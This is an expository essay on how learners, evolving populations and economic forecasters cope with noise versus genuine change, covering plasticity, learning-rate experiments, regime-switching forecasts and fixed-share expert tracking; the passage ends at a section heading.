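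Hedging also stops being useful if the environment changes many times within a generation, because each individual then experiences a mixture of conditions and payoffs within its lifetime largely add up. *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (Hufton, Lin and Galla, 2017) finds a similar pattern in a model of bacteria that switch between a normal type and a "persister" type that copes better with stresses such as antibiotics. Mixed populations do better than uniform ones when the environment switches slowly, and worse when it switches quickly. Random changes are more likely than changes on a fixed schedule to favour a mixture, so a model with regular cycles could underestimate the value of bet-hedging.

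### Why plasticity is not everywhere

Scheiner and Holt (2012) point out in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* that most species have individuals with a range of fixed phenotypes, even though an organism that always developed the best phenotype for its surroundings should beat any fixed type. This could be because plasticity itself reduces fitness, for example by requiring energy to maintain sensors, but biologists have searched hard for such effects and rarely found them. Scheiner and Holt therefore look at the limits on what an organism can know.

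Scheiner (2013), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity*, simulated up to 50 local populations along a line, with the best phenotype changing steadily from one end to the other. Five of the ten genes responded to the environment. Perfect plasticity was possible and had no penalty, so if it didn't evolve, the cause had to be the environment or how the organisms moved. Scheiner ran each combination of settings 20 times, for 10,000 generations each time.

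Whether selection favoured plasticity depended on when the environment changed. In a single population whose environment changed only before individuals developed, larger changes favoured more plasticity. If the environment changed again before selection, and the second change was unrelated to the first, selection did not favour plasticity, because the conditions during development did not help predict the conditions at selection.

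When the two environments were negatively correlated, organisms evolved to respond in the opposite direction. Scheiner gives the example of a plant that needs three weeks to grow new roots and lives where wet months tend to come before dry ones. It should grow more roots when the soil is wet. A researcher who saw this in a greenhouse might call it a mistake, because plants generally need more roots in dry soil.

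Movement favoured plasticity by exposing a lineage to more environments, but it also worked against plasticity because an individual that moved after developing could end up somewhere its phenotype didn't suit. When organisms moved before selection and usually only to nearby places, moderate movement favoured plasticity most. Earlier models had often assumed few populations or equal movement between all of them, and Scheiner found that these assumptions make plasticity more likely to evolve. These results explain why plasticity may be absent, but they don't always favour a middle policy, because where conditions differed from place to place, the usual alternative was a set of local specialists.

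Scheiner and Holt found that populations evolved responses much steeper than the best match to the average conditions when organisms moved before selection and conditions varied greatly over time. They interpret this as bet-hedging, because exaggerated responses gave a lineage a wider range of phenotypes. Scheiner (2014), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XIII. Interactions with developmental instability*, tested the idea by adding genes that produced random variation directly. If separate genes controlled plasticity and random variation, the exaggerated responses disappeared. Random variation evolved only when cues were too unreliable for plasticity. If the same genes controlled both, the random variation limited plasticity.

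Evolution may also fail to produce plasticity where it would be best. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated populations with accurate cues and a small penalty for being plastic. Plasticity was the best long-run strategy in every setting. When the environment changed about every 4,000 generations, populations became more plastic just after each change but then lost the plasticity, because a fixed phenotype avoided the penalty until the next change. When the environment changed every generation, populations evolved plasticity and kept it, because selection had too little time to remove it between changes.

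## Can a learner tell noise from change?

The best learning rate depends on how noisy the readings are and how often the state moves, and a learner may know neither. Suppose the baker has sold about 100 loaves a day for months, varying by chance with a standard deviation of 10, and one day customers want 130. The baker should start baking more if a new office has opened nearby, but not if the extra customers came by chance.

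A learner can compare the two explanations using Bayes' rule. Suppose that jumps in average demand have a standard deviation of 20 loaves. A day at 130 is then about 16 times as likely just after a jump as without one. If demand jumps one day in ten, the probability that it has just jumped is 65%. If it jumps one day in a thousand, the probability is 1.6%, which is why O'Reilly argues that an observer who thinks change is rare should require more evidence of it. If chance variation had a standard deviation of 20 loaves instead of 10, the 65% would fall to 12%.

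The next day's sales help distinguish a jump from noise, because only a jump persists. In the one-in-a-thousand case, a second day at 130 raises the probability of a jump from 1.6% to about 50%, while a return to 100 lowers it to 0.3%.

The same difference lets the baker estimate volatility and noise from past sales. Suppose average demand drifts by a random step with variance v each day, and each day's sales also include noise with variance σ². The change in sales from one day to the next is the step plus today's noise minus yesterday's, so its variance is v + 2σ². Today's noise raises today's change and lowers tomorrow's by the same amount, so successive changes have a covariance of −σ². Drift doesn't affect this covariance, so the baker can use it to estimate σ² and then use the variance to estimate v.

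If the daily changes in sales have a variance of 9 and consecutive changes have a covariance of −4, the noise variance is 4 and the step variance is 1. If the variance is still 9 but the covariance is −1, the noise variance is 1 and the step variance is 7. The best learning rate is 0.39 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. With only 40 days of sales, the estimated covariance has a standard error of at least about 1.5, so the baker could easily mistake one case for the other.

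### When only the rate of change varies

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people learn faster when the world changes more often. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the better colour was correct 80% of the time, but the colours swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first.

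People's learning rates were higher in the volatile phase. In both phases, they were close to those of an ideal learner that estimated volatility from the outcomes. This learner also predicted people's choices better than simple learning rules did, even though the researchers had fitted those rules' learning rates to each person.

Even the ideal learner took time to recognise a swap. After 120 stable trials, it was confident that the environment wouldn't change. Fifteen trials after the first swap, it still assigned a substantial probability to no change, and it needed another 25 trials to recover its confidence. By then it also expected further changes, so it would react faster to the next swap.

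Not every analysis has reproduced the result. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* used the same design but estimated a learning rate for every trial, and found no significant effect of volatility. It suggests that the unequal lengths of the two phases may be partly responsible.

The design also doesn't show whether people can tell change from noise. When an outcome is either right or wrong, its probability fixes its variance, so an experimenter can't vary the noise separately. Someone who treated every run of surprises as a sign of change would have done well in this task.

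### Learners that can represent only one cause

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, built a learner that estimates both quantities. ("Stochasticity" is their word for observation noise.) They began with the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a drifting quantity when v and σ² are known. Its learning rate is

α = (w + v)/(w + v + σ²)

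where w is the variance of the learner's current estimate. Volatility raises α because the state may have moved since the last reading, and noise lowers it because the new reading is less informative. If v and σ² stay constant, α settles where α²/(1 − α) = v/σ².

Piray and Daw's learner isn't given v or σ², so it runs the Kalman filter with many guesses of their values. It gives more weight to the guesses that predict the outcomes well. In simulations it estimated both correctly, and its learning rate rose with volatility and fell with noise.

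They then disabled each half of the learner in turn. A "noise-blind" learner treats noise as small and constant, so it attributes any extra variation to change. A "volatility-blind" learner makes the opposite mistake. The table works through a simplified version in which each learner uses only the variance of the daily changes. The noise-blind learner assumes that σ² is always 1, and the volatility-blind learner assumes the same of v.

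| Step variance v | Noise variance σ² | Variance of daily changes | Best α | Noise-blind α | Volatility-blind α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

When noise increases, the noise-blind learner speeds up when it should slow down, and its mean squared error is 64% higher than necessary. The volatility-blind learner slows down when volatility increases, although it should speed up, and its error is 44% higher than necessary. Piray and Daw found the same reversals in their full model.

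They use the model to reconcile two old theories of animal learning. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall held that surprising outcomes make animals learn faster, while Nicholas Mackintosh held that animals learn faster about reliable cues. There is evidence for both. Rats that had learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone adjusted faster to a stronger shock if the tone had recently sounded a few times without any shock. But when food stopped following a cue, animals that had received it only some of the time kept responding longer than animals that had received it every time.

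In the first experiment, a long stable period ended abruptly, which suggests that the world has changed. In the second, outcomes were irregular from the start, which suggests noise. Piray and Daw's model learns faster in the first case and more slowly in the second, as the animals did. A model that estimates only volatility learns faster in both, which is a mistake in the second case.

Damage to part of the brain can produce a reversal like those in the table. When experimenters changed the relation between a light, a tone and food, healthy rats learned faster afterwards. Rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala learned more slowly than rats with the same damage that had experienced no change. Piray and Daw reproduced this pattern by making their learner treat volatility as small and constant.

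### When noise and volatility both vary

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied noise and volatility separately. Seventy people chose between two shapes whose wins and losses changed over six blocks of 60 trials. Blocks with high volatility and low noise had a similar range of outcomes to blocks with low volatility and high noise, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of the outcomes.

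Participants learned faster when volatility was high, but they didn't consistently learn more slowly when noise was high. When volatility was low, noise raised their learning rates. An ideal learner given the same outcomes adjusted correctly to both. Pulcu and Browning could not reproduce people's behaviour by removing this learner's ability to track either noise or volatility. They came closer by making its estimates of both coarse, in the extreme case just "high" or "low". With these coarse estimates, it often misclassified noise as change.

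Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, found that people in a much larger sample adjusted better. They asked 2,532 people to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird moved between drops, which created volatility, and the wind blew the bags about, which created noise. On average, people's learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise.

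Participants varied widely around the average. Only 526 clearly adjusted in the right direction to both noise and volatility. Another 349 showed the noise-blind pattern and 315 the volatility-blind one, while more than half of participants met none of the three definitions. The noise-blind group scored higher on anxiety and depression than the volatility-blind group, which scored higher on gambling and related problems. But across the whole sample, sensitivity to noise was not significantly related to either set of symptoms. Anxiety and depression were associated with faster learning overall.

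What participants knew about the task may explain some of the disagreement. Fang and Piray's cover story described the bird and the wind as separate causes, whereas Pulcu and Browning did not tell participants how the outcomes arose. Someone who doesn't know whether the state drifts or jumps may reasonably suspect a jump after a large error. More noise produces more large errors, so it can raise the average learning rate of even an ideal learner that expects jumps.

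Two further experiments, with 30 people in each, support this explanation. Participants moved a paddle around a ring to catch beams of light. The average direction of the beams jumped occasionally in one experiment and drifted continually in the other. In both, their spread switched between narrow and wide. The experimenters explained all this beforehand. Large errors sharply raised people's learning rates in the experiment with jumps, but not in the one with drift. Errors of the same size had less effect when the spread was wide.

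The participants also chose between a small paddle, which scored more points for each catch, and a large one, which missed less often. Their choices show whether they had noticed how noisy the beams were. In the experiment with jumps, they used the large paddle on 18% of trials when the spread was narrow and 49% when it was wide, compared with 12% and 63% for an ideal learner. They switched to the large paddle for nearly ten trials on average after the spread widened, but for only about two after a jump in direction. So people can infer an average and a variance together, at least when they know what kinds of change to expect.

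### Fruit bats in a fast-changing environment

In *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics*, Naamani, Shahar and colleagues (2023) tested how animals respond to volatility by putting 25 Egyptian fruit bats, one at a time, in a tent with two feeders. One feeder gave mango juice on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. The feeders swapped roles after two nights for 15 of the bats and every hour, or about every 13 visits, for the other ten.

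The researchers fitted a learning rule to each bat's choices. The average learning rate was 0.22 in the stable environment and 0.14 in the volatile one, the opposite of what Behrens and colleagues found in people. Faster learning would have got the bats more juice in the volatile environment, so rapid change doesn't justify their low learning rate there. A simulated learner with α = 1 got juice on 61% of its visits, and a bat that always stayed after a reward and always left after a failure would have got it on about 65%. The real bats got it on 44%, which isn't significantly different from the 50% expected from choosing at random or always using the same feeder.

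The fitted rates also probably don't measure how fast these bats learned. The learning rule explained the bats' choices no better than a simple tendency to stay after a reward and leave after a failure. In the volatile environment, both models predicted more success than the bats achieved. The effect of a reward on a bat's next choice in that environment also shrank almost to zero over the four nights. If choices hardly depend on rewards, a fitted learning rate means little. The bats seem to have gradually stopped learning, rather than learning steadily at a slower rate.

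Naamani and colleagues suggest that hourly swaps are faster than any the species has to deal with in the wild, where a tree provides food for days or weeks. Piray and Daw's model allows another explanation, that the bats mistook the swaps for noise and so responded less to each reward. An experiment would have to vary the noise as well as the swaps to tell these explanations apart.

### When people know the rates

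Some of these mistakes could come from not knowing the noise or the rate of change. In Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts*, participants could see both values throughout, yet they still reacted too similarly in different environments. In the first of three experiments, 40 people watched a computer draw ten balls in each trial. The computer began by drawing from a mostly red urn and could switch permanently to a mostly blue one before any draw. The main colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of each urn, and the probability of switching was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw. After every ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

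When signals were clearest and switches most likely, a blue ball should typically have raised that probability by 23 percentage points, but participants raised it by only 12. When signals were noisiest and switches least likely, the probability should have risen by 6 points, but they raised it by 2. Participants reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, so this experiment supports only the relative claim that underreaction is worst when signals are clear and the environment is unstable.

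The second experiment produced clearer errors in both directions. Massey and Wu showed 32 students sequences of six balls, chosen so that the correct final probability was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. The students' answers tended to be too high when signals were noisy and switches rare, and too low when signals were clear and switches common. Random error can't easily explain this, because the correct answers were nearly the same in every condition.

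In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. They were right 64% of the time, while an ideal learner would have been right 69%. They also changed their predictions 42% more often than the ideal learner. A participant should start predicting blue when the probability that a switch has happened passes 50%. On average, participants did so at 90% in the clearest, least stable condition and at 11% in the noisiest, most stable one. At 11%, a prediction of blue had a 42% chance of being right, compared with 58% for red.

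*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* describes the same pattern in a brain-imaging experiment that also displayed the probabilities on the screen. Participants overestimated the probability of change when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and they made the same kind of error about the strength of the evidence. Practice may not eliminate this pattern. In Massey and Wu's first experiment, the neglect lessened after the first few trials but persisted to the end.

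### Overreacting to weak evidence

People misjudge weak evidence even when nothing is changing. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades than diamonds and the other with more diamonds than spades, and asked how likely it was to have come from each. Participants reacted too little to strong signals, as in earlier experiments, but too much when the more common suit made up less than 60% of the deck, a range that earlier experiments with a single card or ball had not covered. They treated very weak signals as twice as strong as they were, which by the factor-of-two rule is about enough to remove all the benefit of following them.

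Augenblick and colleagues argue that people usually know which direction a piece of news points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat its strength as closer to average than it is. As a result, they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. This can be a reasonable response to uncertainty, as when the baker moves 5 loaves on a tip of unknown reliability, but it still does harm in an environment where nearly all the cues are weak.

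The same pattern appeared among 500 basketball fans estimating a team's chance of winning. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which reveal little about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

Betting and options markets provide evidence with real money at stake, though nobody can observe the correct probability. If an event has probability p, its uncertainty is p(1 − p). An ideal learner's squared changes in p must on average add up to the fall in uncertainty, so forecasts can be tested without knowing the correct probability. If a forecast goes from 50% to 60% and back, its squared changes add up to 0.02, but uncertainty has not fallen. If this happens regularly, the forecaster is overreacting.

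In data on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index, forecasts moved too much when the outcome was far off, when news should be weakest, and tended to move too little near the end. In the options market, the excess movement disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. Time remaining is only a rough measure of how strong the news is, but these results agree with the experiments, which makes the explanation more plausible.

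People don't always overreact to weak signals. Augenblick and colleagues note that people may ignore very weak information. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* attributes this overreaction to limited attention and argues that it may not occur when people neglect several features of a problem at once. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also assumes limits on attention and processing, and it predicts overreaction when environments are complex and signals are noisy.

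### How much a simple rule loses

A learner that can't reliably separate noise from change could use a simple rule instead. In *The complexity dividend*, Tavoni, Doi and colleagues (2019) calculated how much accuracy it would lose. In their model, a hidden quantity jumps to a new random value with probability h per step (h = 2s in the two-state case), and they measure noise relative to the spread of those values. The most complex strategy is exact Bayesian inference, which considers every possible time since the last jump. Simpler learners mix two learning rates according to recent evidence, use one constant rate, or combine only the latest reading with the long-run average. The simplest either copy the latest reading or always predict the long-run average, as the middle policy does.

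The exact strategy was always the most accurate, but each increase in complexity improved accuracy by less than the one before. The table shows the simplest kind of strategy whose prediction error came within 10% of the exact strategy's.

| How often the state jumps | Noise | Simplest adequate strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Very often | Any level | Predict the long-run average |
| Rarely | Very low | Copy the latest reading |
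| Rarely | Intermediate | Learn, and vary the learning rate |
| Rarely | Very high | Predict the long-run average |

Varying the learning rate is therefore worthwhile only when jumps are rare and noise is moderate. If jumps are frequent, old readings soon become irrelevant. If noise is very low, one reading is enough, and if it is very high, even many readings reveal little before the next jump. When the noise has the same spread as the hidden values, the middle policy comes within 10% of the best possible error once h is above about 0.6.

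Tavoni, Gold and Balasubramanian give rough limits for these ranges in *On the Complexity of Prediction Strategies in Noisy and Changing Environments*. When h exceeds about 0.1, or one jump every ten steps, a learner that varies its rate does little better than one with a constant rate. If noise is very low or very high, this happens at even lower values of h. When h exceeds about 0.25, remembering anything before the latest reading hardly helps either.

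Every strategy in these comparisons has the best settings for its environment, so the results leave out the harm from choosing the wrong ones. The calculations also use a fixed h and noise level. If a long calm period is followed by a turbulent one, a learner that can change its rate has more to gain than these figures indicate.

Tavoni, Doi and colleagues also tested people under six combinations of noise and volatility, including much higher levels of both than earlier experiments used. As the theory predicted, people varied both how far back they looked and how flexibly they adjusted. Earlier experiments mostly used low noise and rare jumps, the conditions in which flexible learning helps most, so they may have made it seem more useful than it usually is.

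## Why do forecasts that ignore the current regime often win?

Economists often model growth rates and exchange rates as switching between hidden states, called regimes. In 1989 James Hamilton described US output as alternating between expansions and recessions, each with its own average growth rate. Such a Markov-switching model estimates those averages and the switching probabilities from past data. With two regimes, it forecasts using the exact update for two hidden states, but the forecaster must estimate every quantity in that update.

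Switching models usually fit past data well, but on new data they often do no better than much simpler models. *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models* (Boot and Pick, 2016) lists disappointing results for exchange rates, house prices, and US output and unemployment.

The simpler model that beats a switching model is sometimes a middle policy and sometimes just a simpler way of adapting. For exchange rates it is usually a random walk, which predicts either no change or the average past change. If a currency alternates between rising and falling trends, either prediction is a middle policy. For output, the usual rival is a linear model that starts from the long-run average and moves the forecast by a fixed fraction of recent deviations from it. This model ignores regimes but still responds to recent data, like a baker who shrinks the latest reading.

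### How a few wrong calls can undo the true model

Daccò and Satchell (1999), in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?*, showed that forecasts based on the true switching model can have a higher mean squared error than a random walk. In their two-trend model, a forecaster who misjudges the coming regime only a small part of the time loses all the benefit of knowing the model.

A simple version of the argument has the forecaster name one regime and predict its average. If the two averages differ by D, each wrong call adds D² to the squared error, so a proportion e of wrong calls adds eD² on average. Always predicting the long-run average adds π(1 − π)D², where π is the frequency of the rarer regime. Naming a regime is therefore better only if

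e < π(1 − π)

When the regimes are equally common, the forecaster must be right more than three times in four to beat the long-run average, the same threshold as for the neighbour's tip. If recessions take up a seventh of the time, the threshold rises to about 88%. Someone who always predicted an expansion would be right 86% of the time and still do slightly worse than the average.

Even a forecaster who knows the current regime perfectly and predicts that it will still hold h periods later beats the long-run average only if ρ^h is above one-half, where ρ is the persistence. Suppose expansions have a 95% chance of continuing each period and recessions have a 70% chance, which makes ρ 0.65. The forecast then beats the average one period ahead but not two, because 0.65² is about 0.42.

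These losses come from treating the more likely regime as certain. Good's theorem implies that weighting the regimes by their correct probabilities would avoid the losses, but forecasters have to estimate those probabilities.

Daccò and Satchell also concluded that mean squared error is a poor way to judge these models. Share prices give some support for this, because a regime may matter for one decision and not for another. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) tests a two-regime model of the Nasdaq-100 share index on 1,771 weeks of data up to September 2026. It reports that the model predicted declines no better than a constant probability did, with a mean squared error of 0.232 for the model's probabilities against 0.233. The model did better on large declines, with an error of 0.039 against 0.043.

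The two regimes differ mainly in how much returns vary. Weekly returns average −0.39% with a standard deviation of 5.5% in the bad regime, and +0.45% with a standard deviation of 2.3% in the good one. Knowing the regime exactly would therefore explain only about 1% of the variance in weekly returns. It would help an investor decide how much risk to take but would hardly help predict next week's return.

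Switching models have also done well. *Improving S&P 500 Volatility Forecasting through Regime-Switching Methods* (2025) found that they generally predicted share-price volatility better than a standard model, although the Markov version was slightly worse during the COVID period. *Markov switching and exchange rate predictability* reports that a switching model strongly outperformed the random walk at short horizons for 9 of 12 exchange rates.

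### Simulations in which the regimes are real

A switching model might lose on real data because the economy doesn't have the regimes it assumes. To rule this out, Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, simulated data that did switch, with most settings close to Hamilton's estimates for US growth. Expansions had a 95% chance of continuing each period, and recessions had a 70% or 85% chance. For each combination of settings, they generated 2,000 series of 200 observations. They fitted a switching model and a linear model to each series and forecast the last 40 observations up to eight periods ahead, re-estimating both models as they went.

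The switching model was slightly better than the linear one. One period ahead, its mean absolute error was 4% to 12% lower, depending on the settings. This advantage disappeared by four periods ahead when recessions were short. With longer recessions, it was still 2% to 4% at four periods but had almost disappeared by eight.

The advantage fades because the current regime soon stops being informative. A forecaster who knows the regime exactly can remove a share ρ^(2h) of the variance that regimes cause h periods ahead. At ρ = 0.65, that share is 42% one period ahead and 3% four periods ahead. By then, both models predict values close to the long-run average.

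Bessec and Bouabdallah also divided the switching model's error into four parts. Mistakes about the current regime contributed almost nothing, since the regimes were far apart compared with the noise. Errors in the estimated parameters made up 10% to 15%. Random noise was the largest part one period ahead, but at longer horizons the largest part came from mispredicting future regimes, at 40% to 65% of the total. Better data about the present would have helped very little, because the model could already identify the current regime but could not predict when it would change.

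More realistic assumptions about regime switches may not help much either. *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities* (2026) fitted models with correct and incorrect assumptions about what drives the switches, and their one-step forecast errors differed by less than 1%. The regimes' averages largely determine a one-step forecast, and the models estimated those averages well under either assumption.

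An advantage this small is hard to detect. Even for forecasts one period ahead, the switching model was significantly better in only 31% of Bessec and Bouabdallah's simulations on average under one standard test, and in 61% under a more sensitive test. Conditions in the simulations were also ideal for the switching model, because its assumptions about the data were correct. A real economy changes in ways that no model includes, which could easily turn a gain of a few per cent into a loss.

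### Using observations from every regime

Boot and Pick looked for a better forecast within the switching model. The standard forecast estimates a regime's average using only the periods that probably belonged to it. If the regime is rare, this leaves few observations to average.

Suppose 5 of the baker's 50 recorded days were festival days, and tomorrow is another. Daily sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, and the true festival average is 5 loaves above the ordinary one. An estimate of the festival average from those 5 days alone has an expected squared error of 20. Boot and Pick's formula instead gives the festival days 58% of the weight and the 45 ordinary days 42%. The estimate is then too low by 2.1 loaves on average, which adds 4.5 to the squared error, but its variance falls from 20 to 7, so the total is about 11.5. If the two averages were 20 loaves apart,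 the ordinary days would get only about 5% of the weight, because using them would cause too much bias.

With three regimes, the best forecast can ignore the regimes. Suppose growth can be low, medium or high, with medium halfway between the other two, and the past contains 40 low periods, 20 medium ones and 40 high ones. If the next period will be medium, a forecaster can average the 20 medium periods or all 100. Both averages are correct in expectation, because the errors from the low and high periods cancel. The average of all 100 has a fifth of the variance, so the forecaster should weight every period equally, even when certain that the next one will be medium. The same forecast would be badly wrong if the next period were low or high.

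When past regimes are uncertain, the standard forecast errs in a different way, by reacting too little. Suppose busy days average 110 loaves and slow days 90, but the baker doesn't know which past days were which. The neighbour correctly gives half of those days an 80% chance of having been busy and the rest a 20% chance. If the baker weights each day's sales by these probabilities, every day counts towards both averages, so the busy average comes out at 103.6 and the slow average at 96.4. For a day that is 80% likely to be busy, the baker would forecast 102 loaves instead of the correct 106.

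Boot and Pick's weights correct for this, so they make the forecast respond more strongly when the regimes are uncertain. In their two-regime calculations, this lowers the mean squared error by up to 11%, and the gain doesn't disappear as data accumulate. A switching model can therefore forecast poorly by adapting either too little or too much.

The test covered 124 quarterly forecasts of US output from 1983 to 2014. Forecasts using two versions of the weights, which handle the uncertainty differently, had a mean squared error 3% to 4% lower than the standard switching forecast, a statistically significant gain. They were also 3% to 4% more accurate than the best linear model, but that difference was not significant. The table compares mean squared errors with those of the linear model, so negative figures favour switching.

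| Period | Standard switching forecast | Boot and Pick's weights | Average probability of the middle regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1993 | −15% | −24% to −26% | 0.65 |
| 1993–2003 | +9% | +8% to +11% | 0.83 |
| 2003–2014 | +2% | −1% to 0% | 0.84 |

The switching forecasts did best in the decade when the economy spent the least time in the middle of its three regimes. Pick's summary, *Forecasting with Markov switching models*, attributes these models' poor record largely to the periods economists chose to test them on. Most of those periods fell largely within the Great Moderation, a long stretch of unusually steady growth that the model classifies as the middle regime.

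The pattern in the table fits this explanation, but three periods in one country are not much evidence. If the explanation is right, the two kinds of model should also do equally well in the middle regime, but the switching forecasts were about 10% worse between 1993 and 2003. That difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters often average the predictions of several models. Under squared loss, the best weights depend on each model's accuracy and how correlated the models' errors are, both of which can be estimated from past results. Yet a plain average often does better than a weighted average based on those estimates. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the weights that forecast best often depended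 little or not at all on the data.

The usual explanation for why equal weights often beat estimated ones, given by Smith and Wallis in 2009, is that estimating the weights adds more error than unequal weights remove. Suppose two unbiased forecasters make independent errors with variances of 9 and 11. The best weighted average of their forecasts puts a weight of 0.55 on the first and has a mean squared error of 4.95. Equal weights give 5.00, only 1% more. A weight that differs from the best one by δ adds 20δ² to the error, so an estimated weight beats 0.5 on average only if its standard error is below 0.05. Estimating the weight that precisely takes about 100 past forecasts, or 25 years of quarterly data.

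The two forecasters would also have to stay equally accurate for those 25 years. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists sudden changes in the economy as another reason estimated weights do badly. It adds that many forecasts contain little information about what they predict, which makes the best weights nearly equal.

This explanation works only if the best weights would improve forecasts little even when known exactly. According to *From Many Models, One* (2025), Elliott and Liao's *Combining Forecasts* (2025) found that the gain can be small in realistic cases, even before any estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) also shows that the usual tests can't distinguish estimated weights from simpler ones, because uncertainty in the underlying models is much larger than the effect of the weights. In some cases where equal weights reportedly won, estimated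 weights may therefore have been just as accurate.

Recent results depend on how much data there is for each weight. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two kinds of forecast, and the network beat their plain average in only 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) combined forecasts of intensive-care patients' measurements in five databases, with separate weights for each measurement. Its estimated weights reduced error by 8.7% compared with the best single model, while the best fixed rule reduced it by 7.9%. Each weight was estimated from far more observations than economists usually have. Committing to whichever model had been best for each measurement reduced error by only 3.8%, because that choice fitted the past data too closely.

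### What tracking costs when nothing is known about the changes

Switching models assume that regimes change at random with fixed probabilities. A forecaster may have no grounds for this or any other assumption about when changes will come. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) shows how to follow whichever of several forecasters is currently best, while limiting the extra loss for every possible sequence of events.

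Their fixed-share algorithm keeps a weight for each of N forecasters, starting with equal weights. In each round it does three things:

1. It averages the forecasters' probabilities, using the current weights.
2. Once the outcome is known, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It takes a fixed share, α, of each forecaster's weight and divides it equally among the others.

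The third step keeps every forecaster's weight above zero, so a forecaster that has done badly for a long time can regain weight quickly when conditions change. The share of weight that moves is α, which is not a learning rate. With two forecasters, the algorithm is the exact update for two hidden states, with α in place of the switching rate s.

The guarantee is simplest for log loss, which is −ln p when a forecaster gave probability p to what happened. Its unit is the nat. A forecaster who always gives two outcomes equal chances loses ln 2, about 0.69 nats, every round. Now compare the algorithm with someone who knew in hindsight which forecaster to follow in each stretch, and who changed forecasters k times in T rounds. If α = k/(T − 1), the algorithm's total loss exceeds that person's by at most

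ln N + k ln(N − 1) + (T − 1)h(k/(T − 1))

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the binary entropy. The first term pays for not knowing which forecaster to start with, the second for not knowing which one to change to, and the third for not knowing when.

Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, give a short proof of a nearly identical bound. The algorithm in effect spreads its belief over every possible sequence of forecasters. A sequence with k changes starts with a weight of

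(1/N) × [α/(N − 1)]^k × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − k)

The algorithm assigns the outcomes a joint probability that is a weighted sum over these sequences, so it is at least as large as the best sequence's contribution. The extra loss is therefore at most the negative logarithm of that sequence's weight, which equals the bound when α = k/(T − 1).

For two forecasters, 1,000 rounds and 100 changes, the bound is about 326 nats, or 3.3 nats per change. Suppose the baker's shop sells out with probability c on each day of a busy spell and 1 − c on each day of a slow one. One forecaster always gives selling out a probability of c, and the other 1 − c. The middle policy is to say 50% every day. The last column shows how large c must be before following the right forecaster in each spell is expected to beat the middle policy by more than the bound.

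| Changes in 1,000 days | Bound on extra loss (nats) | Nats per change | c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 57% |
| 10 | 57 | 5.7 | 67% |
| 100 | 326 | 3.3 | 88% |
| 200 | 501 | 2.5 | 95% |

As changes become more common, each one adds less to the bound, but the total still rises. At c = 80%, perfect switching would gain 193 nats over 1,000 days. That is more than enough to justify tracking through 10 changes, but with 100 changes the bound no longer guarantees that tracking helps.

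Tracking may still win in that case, because the bound covers the worst possible pattern of events, but a baker who knows nothing about the changes can't be sure that it will. If the spells switch at random with s = 0.1, the algorithm with α = 0.1 makes the best possible forecasts and beats the middle policy on average. Even a baker who used only the previous day's result, and weighted it correctly, would gain about 42 nats over the 1,000 days.

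The bound also assumes that the forecaster chose a good α in advance. With 100 changes in 1,000 rounds, setting α at 0.01 instead of 0.1 raises the bound from 326 to about 470 nats. Koolen and de Rooij point out that this penalty grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and they describe versions that learn the switching rate from the data or lower it over time. Guarantees are also weaker for some other losses. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026), which uses fixed share as a standard tool, notes that if losses are only bounded, the limit on the extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the number of changes.

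## Do simulated agents ever evolve not to learn?

A forecaster has to choose a learning rate in advance, and a bad choice can undo the benefit of adapting. In a population, selection can set the rate over many generations. In simulations of this process, the learning rate evolves to zero when feedback is noisy or the world changes quickly, as the loss formula for a constant learning rate predicts. Agents also evolve not to learn for reasons unrelated to noise, such as a short life.

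### Food values that flip

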